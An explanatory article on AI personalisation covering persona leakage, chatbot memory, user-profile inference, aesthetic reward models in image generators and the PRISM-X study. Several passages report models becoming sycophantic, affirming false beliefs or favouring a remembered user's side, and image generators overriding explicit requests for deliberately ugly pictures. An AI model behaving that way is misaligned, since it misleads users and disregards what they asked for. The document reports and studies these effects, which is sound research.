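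The system prompt containing this ban may have changed how GPT-5.5 judges goblins. In the LessWrong test, the model had to say in one word whether goblins were good or bad. It answered "bad" all ten times without a system prompt and "good" all ten times with the Codex prompt. That prompt contains many other instructions, so the ban may not be responsible, but an instruction meant to suppress a word could also change a judgement.

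Retiring Nerdy also took a choice away from the people who liked it, and there may be remedies that keep such a personality available. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it also mentioned them in 39.4% of answers under other prompts. They then repeated the training with added answers that the original model had written without a system prompt. Goblin mentions fell to 4.0% under the other prompts and stayed above 60% under the training prompt. If the method works for large models trained with rewards, a developer could offer an eccentric personality without making the assistant eccentric for users who had not chosen it.

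### Changes that are harder to notice

Mentions of goblins are easy to find because anyone can search for the word. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression only weakly connected to what the context needs, and reports few comparable measurements for the newest models. So even conspicuous habits may go uncounted, and shifts in tone or judgement are even harder to detect.

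Such a shift can have far more serious effects than mentions of goblins. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates on consequential tasks were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and they affirmed false beliefs more often, particularly when the user expressed sadness. Their scores on standard benchmarks did not drop. If training for a warm personality carried over to the default, as Nerdy's did, people who had never asked for warmth could get less accurate answers, and standard benchmarks might not detect the problem. There is no evidence that this has happened in ChatGPT.

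Zhao and colleagues' results give more reason to worry that sycophancy could spread to users who had not chosen a personality. Sycophancy learned only under a persona prompt still appeared in 46.1% of tests under other prompts, compared with 0.4% for goblins. Some of it may have been present before training, so the effect of training could be smaller than these figures suggest. Sycophancy would also be harder to filter out, because a developer can delete every answer that contains "goblin" but would have to judge whether each agreement was justified. Wu and colleagues warn that banning words can change a model's wording without changing its judgements. A developer who adds a warm personality would do better to test the model's default answers before and after, including how often they agree with users who are wrong.

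## Personalisation from memory and conversation history

Memory lets an assistant adapt to people who have never opened its settings, but the assistant has to infer what each user is like and can be wrong. In tests on real conversations, language models drew conclusions about users that the evidence didn't support and treated too many of their conclusions as relevant. People preferred the personalised answers to generic ones less than half the time.

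### What ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude remember

ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, kept a list of notes and relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes the system that has largely replaced it. A background process goes through past conversations and picks out what seems useful, without users having to ask. It also revises what it has saved over time. Once July has passed, it changes the note that the user is going to Singapore to say that they went.

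According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can draw on past chats, saved notes, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT looks for context when that seems likely to help, rather than searching all of these for every answer, and it determines what is relevant. OpenAI may also train its models on remembered information from personal accounts if "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Information remembered about one person can therefore contribute to ChatGPT's default behaviour for everyone.

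Google and Anthropic offer similar features. The table draws on the companies' help pages, including Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, and on The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*.

| Assistant | What memory draws on | What the user can inspect | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Past chats, saved notes, custom instructions, files, connected apps | A summary, and some of the sources behind an answer | Correct the summary, delete sources, switch memory off, or open an unpersonalised temporary chat |
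| Gemini | Saved information, past chats, connected apps | Saved information, past chats, and a label on answers that used saved information | Edit or delete saved information, delete chats, disconnect apps, or switch the features off |
| Claude | Topics it picks out during chats | A file for each topic | Edit or delete a file, pause or reset memory, or switch it off for one chat |

Claude's memory is on by default, and Google announced the same default for Gemini's use of past chats. Claude leaves out sensitive topics unless the user chooses to include them, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork*. In August 2026, Claude began adding topics to memory during a chat instead of summarising the chat afterwards. The Next Web points out that this removes a pause in which users might have decided a conversation wasn't worth keeping.

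Claude's topic files are the easiest of these records to check, because users can read and edit them directly. ChatGPT's summary may leave out details that OpenAI considers less relevant or unsuitable, and the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped the answer. Google warns that Gemini's label sometimes appears by mistake.

Removing a fact from an assistant's memory can take several steps. In ChatGPT, choosing "Don't mention this again" makes the fact less likely to come up but leaves its source in place, and deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a note saved from it. If Gemini got the fact from a connected app, Google tells users to delete the chats that mention it and disconnect the app, since either could supply the fact again.

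OpenAI judges its memory by whether ChatGPT carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current as time passes. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites the company's own scores, in which adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026 and factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%. But an assistant could score well on all three aims and still bring up things the user would rather it left out.

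### Extracting a profile from conversations

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, divide personalisation from past conversations into three stages. The system extracts attributes of the user, selects those relevant to a new request, and uses them in its answer. The researchers collected 550 conversations from 50 real users, mostly from WildChat, a public set of ChatGPT conversations. They then had three hired annotators judge the output of each stage, producing 5,949 judgements of attributes, 11,919 of relevance and 1,101 of answers. The results therefore show what strangers thought would suit the users.

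In the first stage, Llama 3.3 70B listed lasting facts and preferences stated or implied in a conversation. The annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the attributes when the conversations were real instead of synthetic. Researchers often test personalisation on synthetic conversations, in which the "user" is a character with preferences to reveal, whereas real people mostly want something done and reveal their preferences only incidentally, if at all.

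Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to sort 1,225 doubtful attributes by type of error. Of these, 54% were overgeneralisations from narrow evidence, such as the conclusion from one translation request that a user "is learning French". Another 20% lacked evidence, and 16% wrongly attributed details of a task to the user, such as five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter.

The French example shows why a plausible inference can usually be wrong. Suppose that 5% of users are learning French, and that in any month 60% of the learners and 10% of everyone else ask for a French translation. Of 1,000 users, 30 learners and 95 others will ask, so only 24% of those who ask are learning the language. (The figures are invented, but learners will often be a minority of the people who need a translation.)

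Suppose one of the 95 has a French landlord. The next time the landlord writes, an assistant that has recorded "is learning French" might explain the grammar and invite the user to try translating the last paragraph, when the user only wants to know whether the rent is going up. The second letter also looks like further evidence that the user is learning French. Two requests in different months would raise the chance that the user is a learner to 65% if they were independent, but they aren't, because someone with a French landlord will keep needing translations.

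Many of these errors seem fixable. Zhang and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the annotators' judgements to flag unsupported attributes, which the original model then revised. In a trial with 250 attributes, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. But the annotators agreed with one another only modestly (Cohen's kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the attributes they accepted may be wrong.

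### Deciding what is relevant

A correct attribute can still be irrelevant to the request. In the second stage, the annotators and five language models received new requests alongside attributes of particular users, and marked which attributes should affect the answer. Each annotator marked about 20% of the attributes, while the models marked 40% to 60%.

The models also agreed with one another (average kappa of 0.60) more than the annotators did (0.43), and much more than models agreed with annotators (0.30). Different companies trained these models, so the tendency to over-personalise isn't specific to one developer. Similar training data or methods may explain it, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

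Suppose an assistant has 100 attributes on file and people would consider 20 of them relevant. At the rates measured for GPT-5.4, it would select about 16 of those 20 and about 33 of the other 80, or roughly twice as many irrelevant attributes as relevant ones.

In one of the study's examples, a user whose profile describes them as creative asks about the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory. A small model, Qwen3-4B, classed this trait as relevant because a creative person might appreciate more examples. After training on the annotators' judgements, it classed the trait as irrelevant, on the grounds that a basic definition should stay the same whatever the user's personality. The training raised the share of its selections that people agreed with from 27% to 61%, but the trained model also missed more of the attributes that people considered relevant. A developer has to choose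 between including irrelevant attributes and missing relevant ones, and the choice determines how much of the user's past comes into each conversation.

### Whether the answers improve

In the third stage, Zhang and colleagues gave the models only the attributes that most annotators considered relevant. This removed the errors of the second stage and should have made personalisation easier. The annotators compared each personalised answer with a generic one on a five-point scale, where 3 meant no preference. In 54.6% of cases, they rated the personalised answer no better than the generic one.

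"No better" includes ties, and the average rating was 3.18, so personalisation helped slightly overall. It slightly improved answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but worsened those from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. When the same five models acted as judges, their average ratings ranged from 3.41 to 4.02, so a developer who relied on them would overestimate how much users benefit.

Some of the model judges rewarded answers for mentioning the user's attributes, as in "Given your interest in machine learning...", whether or not the rest of the answer had changed. The human judges rated answers with and without such phrases almost equally. The models that used these phrases most often in their own answers also rewarded them most as judges, but with only five models, this is weak evidence of a general pattern.

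The annotators were not the users, so they could not know whether a particular person would have found an answer useful. Someone who has discussed their asthma for months may value a brief reference to it that a stranger finds pointless. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the models' ratings were inflated than that personalisation is unhelpful.

An assistant without a memory of the user can ask about their preferences instead. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Reasoning*, tested 21 models on this with a method called PrefDisco. The model received a problem from a simulated user with hidden preferences, such as for plain language or analogies, and could ask questions for up to five turns before answering. Li and colleagues compared the result with a generic answer and with one written from the user's full list of preferences:

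score = 100 × (fit after asking − fit of generic answer) / (fit with full list − fit of generic answer)

If the generic answer is rated 3.0 for fit with the user, the answer after asking 2.8 and the answer from the full list 4.0, the score is −20. Scores were negative for 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task (29.0%). In those 61, users would have been better off overall if the model had not tried to personalise. Each combination covers many conversations, so this doesn't mean that 29% of individual attempts failed.

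The models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to tailor their answers to the user better. Giving the models a full list of the user's preferences still reduced accuracy, from 65.2% for generic answers to 61.8%, with the largest losses in mathematics. Language models simulated the users and wrote the scoring criteria, and the models tested are now at least a year old, so the exact figures may not apply to current assistants.

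Li and colleagues also explain why even an accurate memory can mislead. Their example is Alice, who wants precise medical terminology when studying for an exam but plain language in an emergency. A memory that she "prefers technical explanations" would be accurate for her studies but wouldn't help in the emergency. Zhang and colleagues define attributes as stable and independent of context, which fits facts about a person better than it fits many of their preferences.

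### What users want personalised and what they get

Whether people want personalisation depends heavily on the task. In *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues surveyed 1,200 people in the United States in April and May 2025 about 60 kinds of request. Two-thirds wanted a personalised answer about what to make for dinner, but only 21% wanted one about Python code. When participants wrote instructions about what to personalise, 22% asked the chatbot not to personalise work or professional topics and 9% wanted personalisation only for work, so no single default could satisfy both groups.

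Wang and colleagues then had 800 people put standard questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts and send back the answers. For most of the questions that appeared in both studies, they concluded that the chatbots personalised more than people wanted. They measured personalisation as the share of recommendations outside the five most common ones. This measure also counts random variation, and ChatGPT can recommend different films to the same person on different days, so the finding of too much personalisation is uncertain.

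The evidence of too little personalisation is clearer. ChatGPT suggested Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 people, although cuisine was one of the subjects on which people most wanted tailored answers. It also made some poorly matched recommendations. It recommended Grindr, a dating app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom identified as queer men.

Many users didn't know that the chatbot was keeping information about them. Of the ChatGPT users, 68% were unaware of its memory, including 55% of those for whom it had stored something. Users couldn't reliably find out by asking the chatbot. When they had entered their names in the settings, ChatGPT still said it didn't know their name 39% of the time.

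After looking through what ChatGPT had stored, 91% of participants said they would keep using memory. By the end of the study, after they had seen the personalised answers, only 26% wanted to leave personalisation on. The figures for Gemini were 92% and 27%. The study had asked participants about loans and housing and invited ChatGPT users to hand over their memory logs, which may have made them warier than in ordinary use. Both companies have since redesigned their memory features. Still, people seem to judge memory quite differently once they have seen how it affects the answers.

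### Memory and sycophancy

An assistant that remembers a user's opinions can agree with them before the user states them in the current conversation. For example, a man might complain to an assistant for months that his brother is selfish, then ask how the two of them should split the cost of their mother's care. An assistant that remembers the complaints may already favour his side, whereas one without memory would have to weigh the case he presents. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people whose conduct a chatbot had endorsed were less willing to repair a relationship, so this agreement could also affect users' lives outside the chat.

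Tolety, Mika and colleagues argue in *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment* that naively maximising personalisation will "almost inevitably" produce sycophancy, because users give higher ratings to assistants that agree with them and keep using them. They also identify a commercial incentive to personalise, since an assistant that has stored a lot about its user is harder to leave. But this is a position paper with no measurements, and "almost inevitably" is too strong because the outcome depends on what the developer rewards.

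Shomik Jain and colleagues tested the effect in 2025, using two weeks of real conversation history from 38 people. Models tended to agree with users more when they had this history, and a memory profile increased agreement most, though the effect differed between models. Models also reflected a user's viewpoint more, but only when they could infer it accurately. Better extraction would therefore prevent mistakes like the French lessons, but it could also make the assistant echo its user's views more.

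Agreement is harder to judge on questions with no correct answer. Tolety and colleagues ask whether a model is being sycophantic when it shares a user's harmless opinion and nobody can establish the truth. It seems fine for an assistant to recommend quiet restaurants to someone who hates noise. In the brother's case, the user needs to hear how the arrangement might look from the other side, and remembering his complaints gives the assistant a good reason to mention it. This memory could therefore reduce sycophancy if the developer trained the assistant to use it that way.

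### Inferred preferences and the user's own

A remembered profile is an interpretation of the user that can be wrong. The user supplies the evidence, but the developer's system determines what to extract from it, what to keep and when to apply it. When ChatGPT acts on a mistaken inference, its answer is personalised in that it depends on who the user is, but it may reflect neither the user's preferences nor the developer's.

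People have objected to this loss of control. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user called Deltarune complained about the automatic summary. A reply said the summary was not meant to replace the notes that users control, and acknowledged the concern about a summary containing information that didn't match them. ChatGPT users can still switch back to the older list of saved notes where that option is available.

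The usual defence of inference, made by Li and colleagues, is that people can't list everything they want. The instructions in Wang and colleagues' survey support this, since some were as vague as "Personalize where a unique response is required", which no system could follow. Even people who know what they want may not think to write it down. OpenAI gives the example of a photographer who asks what to buy for an automatic underwater flash. Without memory, ChatGPT provides a long checklist of compatible parts, but with memory it recommends a particular trigger for the camera, housing and flash the photographer owns. Few people would feel that ChatGPT had imposed its own preferences on them by remembering their camera.

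The defence works better for facts like these than for tastes. In another of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT plans a trip to Singapore for someone who likes wildlife photography and quiet dinners. It ranks hawker centres, the city's famous food halls, last of five suggestions because the user dislikes cramped seating. The user may be grateful, or may have been willing to sit at a cramped table for one of the best meals of the trip. A dislike mentioned in one conversation doesn't show how much the person would give up to avoid it.

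ChatGPT at least states its reason in that answer, so the user can object. Zhang and colleagues' annotators were almost indifferent to explicit mentions of a user's attributes, which suggests that an assistant could disclose the assumptions behind an answer without making the answer much worse. It should do so when an assumption has changed a recommendation, because the user might otherwise never learn there was something to correct.

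The assistant could also ask before saving an uncertain inference. "Are you learning French, or do you just need the translation?" takes a few seconds to answer and would spare the tenant months of unwanted grammar explanations. Participants in *PRISM-X* were also more accepting of personalisation when they took an active part in it. Too many questions would be irritating, so the assistant should ask only about inferences that would change many later answers, and can remember a detail such as the user's camera without asking.

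## Image generators that learn one person's taste

Someone who asks for a picture of "a cat in a field of poppies" has not specified the light, the colours or how realistic the cat should be, and people's tastes in these things differ widely. Most developers have settled such details with scoring models trained on many people's pooled ratings. The image generator Midjourney also lets each user build a profile of their own taste. Both approaches are usually meant to produce attractive pictures, so requests for deliberately ugly ones are a useful test of whether a generator follows the user's words or the pooled taste.

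### How a scoring model learns what looks good

One of the most widely used scoring models is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, from LAION, a non-profit that publishes datasets for training AI. It scores pictures from roughly 1 to 10. A model called CLIP first turns a picture into a list of numbers representing its content, and a small network then uses those numbers to predict how much people would like the picture.

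Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings behind LAION's predictor. About 60% of the 428,632 training images came from an English-language photography contest site, where each received an average of about 210 votes. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active supplied 87.4% of those ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the rest. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, chose the network's design and the mix of datasets largely by eye. Taylor and colleagues conclude that he designed the predictor to his own taste. This is a little strong, since contest voters supplied most of the scores, but his taste did determine how much their votes counted.

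The predictor learns only the average rating of each picture. A photograph that everyone rates 5 has the same average as one that half the voters rate 1 and half rate 9, although the second may be many people's favourite. The researchers who collected the contest votes found that pictures with more disagreement tended to be unconventional. They also found lower scores in contests on negative themes such as fear, so the predictor may have learned to give lower scores to gloomy subjects.

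Later scoring models, such as ImageReward, PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS), base their scores on the user's request as well as the picture. Like the reward models for chat assistants, they are trained on people's comparisons, in this case between pictures made for the same request. ImageReward's comparisons came from hired annotators, and PickScore's came from users of a public web app who wrote their own requests.

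HPSv3, from 2025, selected its annotators and training data more strictly. Annotators had to reach 80% agreement with professional artists, and the developers trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. This probably removed careless ratings, but it also removed the pairs on which tastes differ most.

### How scores produce a common look

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues) lists four uses for scoring models: filtering training data, evaluating generators, supplying the reward in training and screening finished images. A preference in the scores can therefore affect a generator at several stages.

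LAION used its predictor to filter a collection of 5.86 billion images. About 1.2 billion images with English captions scored at least 4.5, and about 625,000 scored at least 6.5. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on images selected this way. To see what the predictor favours, Taylor and colleagues ran it on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored at least 6.5, and none of those came from the museum's Islamic, Egyptian or African collections. Among paintings on the website WikiArt, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic Paris street scenes, scored at least 6.5, compared with one of 762 by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí.

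Some filtering of training images is clearly useful. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes sorting 39 million images by aesthetic score. Drab images crowded with text scored low, and professional-looking photographs and paintings scored high. Few users would miss the drab images, but the same cut-off can also exclude a Dalí painting, and a generator trained on little surrealism may have difficulty producing it on request.

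Developers also use scores as rewards during training. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes separate rewards for matching the request, aesthetic quality and portraits. The portrait reward "specifically optimizes facial attractiveness" along with realistic skin and hair, so a user who asks for a portrait of a tired bus driver may get a handsome one without asking for it. The LAION predictor is also still used as a reward, for example in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026).

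*Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that several scoring models gave inappropriately low scores to richly detailed, highly aesthetic pictures. A generator trained on such scores would learn the scoring model's errors as well as the raters' tastes.

### Midjourney's personal profiles

Midjourney also relied on pooled taste at first. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*, the company said its algorithms had filled the gaps in a request with preferences that generally reflected its community's. Personalisation fills them with the user's preferences instead.

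A user builds a profile by picking the picture they prefer from each of a series of pairs, so they don't need to describe their taste in words. Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards* says that a profile needs 40 ratings to start and should be fairly stable by 200, though 2,000 will still improve it. A choice between two pictures conveys at most one bit of information, so 40 ratings can convey up to 40 bits, more than four times as much as ChatGPT's whole menu of personalities and characteristics.

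Users can set the profile's strength. Midjourney's *Personalization*, written for Version 6, explains that the "stylize" parameter controls how much of the profile the system applies, on a scale from 0 to 1000 with a default of 100. Midjourney's *Stylize* describes the same parameter as a slider for artistic flair, and warns that a high setting can take the picture away from the exact details of the request. Users who want images that strongly reflect their taste and also follow their request literally may therefore have to compromise.

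Midjourney's guides explain how to build and use a profile, but not how it changes the model's calculations. The profile might be an extra input alongside the request, or it might adjust part of the model. Two details make an extra input more likely. Each profile has a short code that the user adds to the request, and Midjourney let users carry Version 7 profiles over to Version 8, which would be harder if a profile consisted of changes to the old model's weights. But the company could have rebuilt each profile for Version 8 from the user's saved ratings.

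It is also unclear whether personalisation is on by default in the latest version, 8.2. Version 7 was the first to have it on by default, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Midjourney Releases V7, Its First New AI Image Model*. Midjourney required users to unlock a profile before they could use Version 8.1, but that does not mean the profile was applied to every picture. Midjourney's *Version 8.2* promises that personalisation will "understand" users' taste much better, but does not mention the default. Users can check whether personalisation is on because its button changes colour.

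### The house look underneath

A profile adapts a model that already has a style. Midjourney offers a setting called Raw to remove what it calls "default styling", so the company recognises that its pictures have a house look. When it made 8.1 the standard version, Midjourney told users that personalisation and aesthetics remained consistent with Version 7. With 8.2 it set out to make pictures more "creative, bold, sophisticated, edgy and fresh". Users who had spent hours rating pictures kept their profiles, but Midjourney had changed the style those profiles applied to.

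The company also chooses the pictures that users rate. If every image in the pool is polished, someone who likes rough, badly lit snapshots can only pick the less polished of each pair, so their profile may record a mild preference where they have a strong one. Midjourney says that 8.2 has a much larger and better pool, which should help.

According to Midjourney's *Moodboards*, users can upload their own images instead of choosing from Midjourney's pool, and the system takes a style from them. A photographer could upload 30 of her own blurred pictures without waiting for Midjourney to show her any. Each version of a moodboard gets a code that keeps working even if she later changes or deletes the board. That gives her more control over changes than ChatGPT's users have, although the same code could produce different results on a new model.

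Midjourney also keeps some older models available. *Midjourney 8.2*, a guide from another company, VidMuse, suggests returning to 8.1 for restrained, literal pictures. For images in ChatGPT, OpenAI offers dozens of preset style filters and updates them to reflect emerging trends, so they follow popular taste rather than the individual's.

The codes also make a person-swap test fairly easy, because users can apply another person's profile by entering its code, according to the Version 6 guide. Someone could generate the same ten requests with their own profile and with a stranger's, have a friend hide which is which, and then choose the picture they prefer from each pair. If they chose their own profile's pictures only about half the time, the profile would be doing little to match their taste, however much it changed the results.

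### Requests for ugly pictures

*Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of a conflict between pooled taste and a user's request. The researchers took 300 captions of everyday photographs and assigned each two to four faults, drawn from 12 aspects of a picture such as lighting, colour and detail. A language model then rewrote each caption as a request for a picture with those faults. Each generator made one picture from the plain caption and one from the rewritten request.

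A language model judged which of the two pictures better matched the rewritten request. The generator succeeded if the judge chose the picture made for that request, even if that picture was only a slightly better match. The table gives results for six of the ten generators, along with HPSv3 scores. HPSv3 rated both pictures against the plain caption, so its scores are roughly ratings of attractiveness. The scores for ordinary pictures are calculated from the published scores and differences.

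| Generator | Success rate | HPSv3 score, ordinary picture | HPSv3 score, picture meant to be ugly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 56.0% | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | 36.3% | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| Flux Krea | 78.3% | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| SD3.5M | 70.7% | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| SD3.5M-PickScore | 68.7% | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana | 99.0% | 12.1 | 2.7 |

DanceFlux is a version of Flux Dev trained further on an aesthetic reward. That training raised the score of its ordinary pictures but reduced its success rate from 56.0% to 36.3%. When users asked for an ugly picture, DanceFlux produced one that scored higher on HPSv3 than Flux Dev's ordinary pictures.

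Training on PickScore had a subtler effect. SD3.5M's success rate barely changed, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the pictures it was asked to make ugly scored 10.7 instead of 6.5, so it seems to have followed those requests less fully, though still enough to pass.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether DanceFlux just lacked a suitable starting point. They gave it pictures that Nano Banana, Google's image model, had successfully made ugly, and asked it to rework them according to the same requests. DanceFlux still tidied the pictures up, raising their HPSv3 scores by 3.13 points on average. Flux Krea raised them by 2.18.

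### Pictures that followed the request and scored lower

Guo and colleagues then gave scoring models the rewritten request and both pictures. A model was correct if it gave the higher score to the picture that the language-model judge had chosen. CLIP and BLIP are general models for matching pictures with text, and developers have built many scoring models on them. CLIP was correct 91.3% of the time and BLIP 96.5%. PickScore was correct 85.1% of the time, ImageReward 76.2% and HPSv2.1 56.5%. HPSv3 was correct only 38.1% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. In one example, the request called for poor lighting and a noisy, low-quality image. HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the picture that followed the request and 11.56 to a clean picture that didn't.

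The judge was a language model, and GPT-5-Chat agreed with it only 85.3% of the time, so some individual verdicts are doubtful. But errors in judging can hardly explain a result as low as HPSv3's. The requests were not too hard to understand either, since CLIP and BLIP could usually match them to the right picture.

The results were similar for unhappy faces. Guo and colleagues edited happy faces to look angry, fearful or sad, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and gave the scoring models a description of the negative emotion. HPSv3 scored the face that matched the description higher in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness, while BLIP did so in 96%, 79% and 95%. A poster by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) also compares images generated from requests for social criticism, such as anti-war images. HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's polished version higher than Flux Krea's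 harsher one in all 20 pairs.

This conflict cannot show up in ordinary requests, because a good picture both matches the request and looks attractive. Suppose a reward is a weighted average of match and attractiveness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If someone asks for a blurred, badly lit picture of a cat, a blurred, dark one might score 0.9 for match and 0.2 for attractiveness, while a crisp, sunny one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The blurred picture gets the higher reward only if match has more than about 64% of the weight. If the user had just asked for a cat, both pictures would match equally well, and the crisp one would get the higher reward whenever attractiveness had any weight.

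Requiring a minimum match with the request doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* gives no reward to pictures whose CLIP match with the request falls below a threshold, and in one version multiplies the reward for the rest by a factor for aesthetic improvement. A crisp picture of a cat still matches a request for a cat, so it might pass the threshold and then earn a higher reward for its aesthetics.

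### Whether the default should be attractive

One objection is that most people want attractive pictures. Someone who asks for a birthday card with a cat on it would be annoyed to get a blurred image, and the generator has to use some style when the user doesn't specify one. Requests for ugly pictures are probably rare, so a developer might reasonably accept poor results on them in exchange for better results on common requests.

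Guo and colleagues accept part of this, saying that a system may favour general preferences by default, provided it follows a user who explicitly asks for something else. The disagreement is therefore about whether an attractive default must make the generator worse at following such requests. Their results suggest that it doesn't. Nano Banana's ordinary pictures scored about the same on HPSv3 as Flux Dev's, yet it complied with 99.0% of the requests for ugly ones. HPSv3 is a poor measure of beauty, and Google hasn't necessarily found a general solution, but a generator can evidently make conventionally attractive pictures and still stop when asked.

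Flux Krea also did well, although its developers had trained it on aesthetic preferences too. They had criticised averaged taste for producing compromises that please nobody. Guo and colleagues suggest that Flux Krea stayed more flexible because its training either was lighter or followed a less general taste. Their results are therefore evidence against heavy training on some pooled rewards, but not against giving a generator a style.

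Users of existing models have some remedies. Guo and colleagues found that negative guidance, which steers a generator away from qualities the user lists, sometimes produced uglier pictures than Nano Banana, but only with careful tuning. They recommend that developers let users set how strongly general preferences affect the result. Midjourney's Raw and stylize settings come close to this, and a moodboard of bleak photographs might go further. Running the same 300 requests through Midjourney with and without such a moodboard would be a useful test, since it was not among the ten generators in the experiment.

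## PRISM-X: generic, pooled and individual training compared by the same people

*PRISM-X*, published in May 2026, provides the most direct evidence of what individual training adds to pooled training. Participants in the 2023 PRISM study returned to compare four models without knowing which was which. They liked the individually trained model best, but the model trained on everybody's ratings achieved about three-quarters as much improvement over a generic one. Giving a model a written description of the user made its answers less popular.

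### The ratings from 2023

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in November and December 2023. Participants first described their values and wrote instructions for an ideal AI model in a survey. Each then held about six conversations. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant, and two were about something controversial where they lived.

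Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation and gave two answers to rate at each turn. This produced 68,371 ratings, about 46 per person.

OpenAI told its InstructGPT contractors what to reward, but Kirk and colleagues gave their participants no guidelines on what made an answer good. They also linked each rating to a participant, so that a model could later learn who liked what. They told the models to keep answers to 50 words, partly to stop length from influencing the ratings. All the participants spoke English, and they were disproportionately White, Western and educated.

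### Four models and the differences between them

In September 2025, 530 of these people, from 52 countries, took part in the follow-up. All the models they compared came from Meta's Llama family.

| Model | How the researchers made it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Llama 3.1 8B, with Meta's own preference training | The developer's tuning |
| Pooled | The generic model, trained further on all the PRISM ratings | The pool's preferences |
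| Individual | The same further training, with a learned code for each person | The person's own ratings |
| Prompted | Llama 8B or 70B, with text about the person in the system prompt | A description of the person |

All four models include Meta's tuning, so the experiment can measure what pooled and individual training add to the developer's work, but not how much of an answer comes from the developer. Participants in 2023 were rating answers from other companies' models, so a model trained on their pooled favourites may also have picked up some of those companies' styles.

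Participants held four conversations, three of the same kinds as in 2023 and one about their emotional wellbeing. In each, they wrote one opening message, saw four answers, and chose the one they preferred and the one that felt most personalised. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, and ranked and rated them. The researchers changed the models' positions and labels between conversations so that participants could not carry over an opinion of "Model A".

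### Training a model on one person's ratings

The pooled model learned by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for tuned models given earlier shows the reward that a tuned model implies:

implied reward = λ × ln(P_tuned(answer) / P_start(answer)) + constant

Here λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The constant is the same for any two answers to one request, so it disappears from the gap between them:

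gap(A, B) = λ × ln(P_tuned(A) / P_start(A)) − λ × ln(P_tuned(B) / P_start(B))

Training puts this gap into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the model to make the raters' choices as likely as possible. As with an ordinary reward model, the formula does not depend on who the rater is.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, introduced a version called P-DPO that does include the rater. The model receives a code u for the person along with the request, so its probabilities can differ between people. For each comparison in which person u preferred A to B, training minimises

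loss = −[α × ln σ(gap with u's code) + (1 − α) × ln σ(gap with a generic code)]

where σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the Bradley-Terry probability. The first term fits the model to the person. The second fits it to everyone, which gives it a reasonable way to answer people whose ratings it has never seen. The number α sets the balance between the two, and *PRISM-X* used 0.5 for both α and λ.

Suppose the starting model gives direct and cautious answers equally often, and 60% of all choices favour the direct one, but Ana chooses the cautious one nine times in ten. With unlimited data, the model would give direct answers 69% of the time under the generic code. Under Ana's code, the odds of a cautious answer would be (0.9/0.1)^(1/0.5), or 81 to 1, so she would get one about 99% of the time.

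Ana's actual code would have to come from far fewer ratings. In *PRISM-X*, a code is a set of learned numbers that takes up the space of ten word fragments at the start of the input. Each code is a blend of ten patterns that all users share, and a person's ratings determine only the ten weights. This makes it feasible to learn a code from a few dozen ratings, but the code can only approximate a taste that isn't a blend of those patterns.

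### How much the individual code added

The table compares each model with the generic one. The last column divides the pooled model's improvement by the individual model's.

| Measure | Individual | Pooled | Prompted | Pooled share of the individual model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite opening answer (generic: 22.0%) | 31.8% | 28.5% | 17.7% | 66% |
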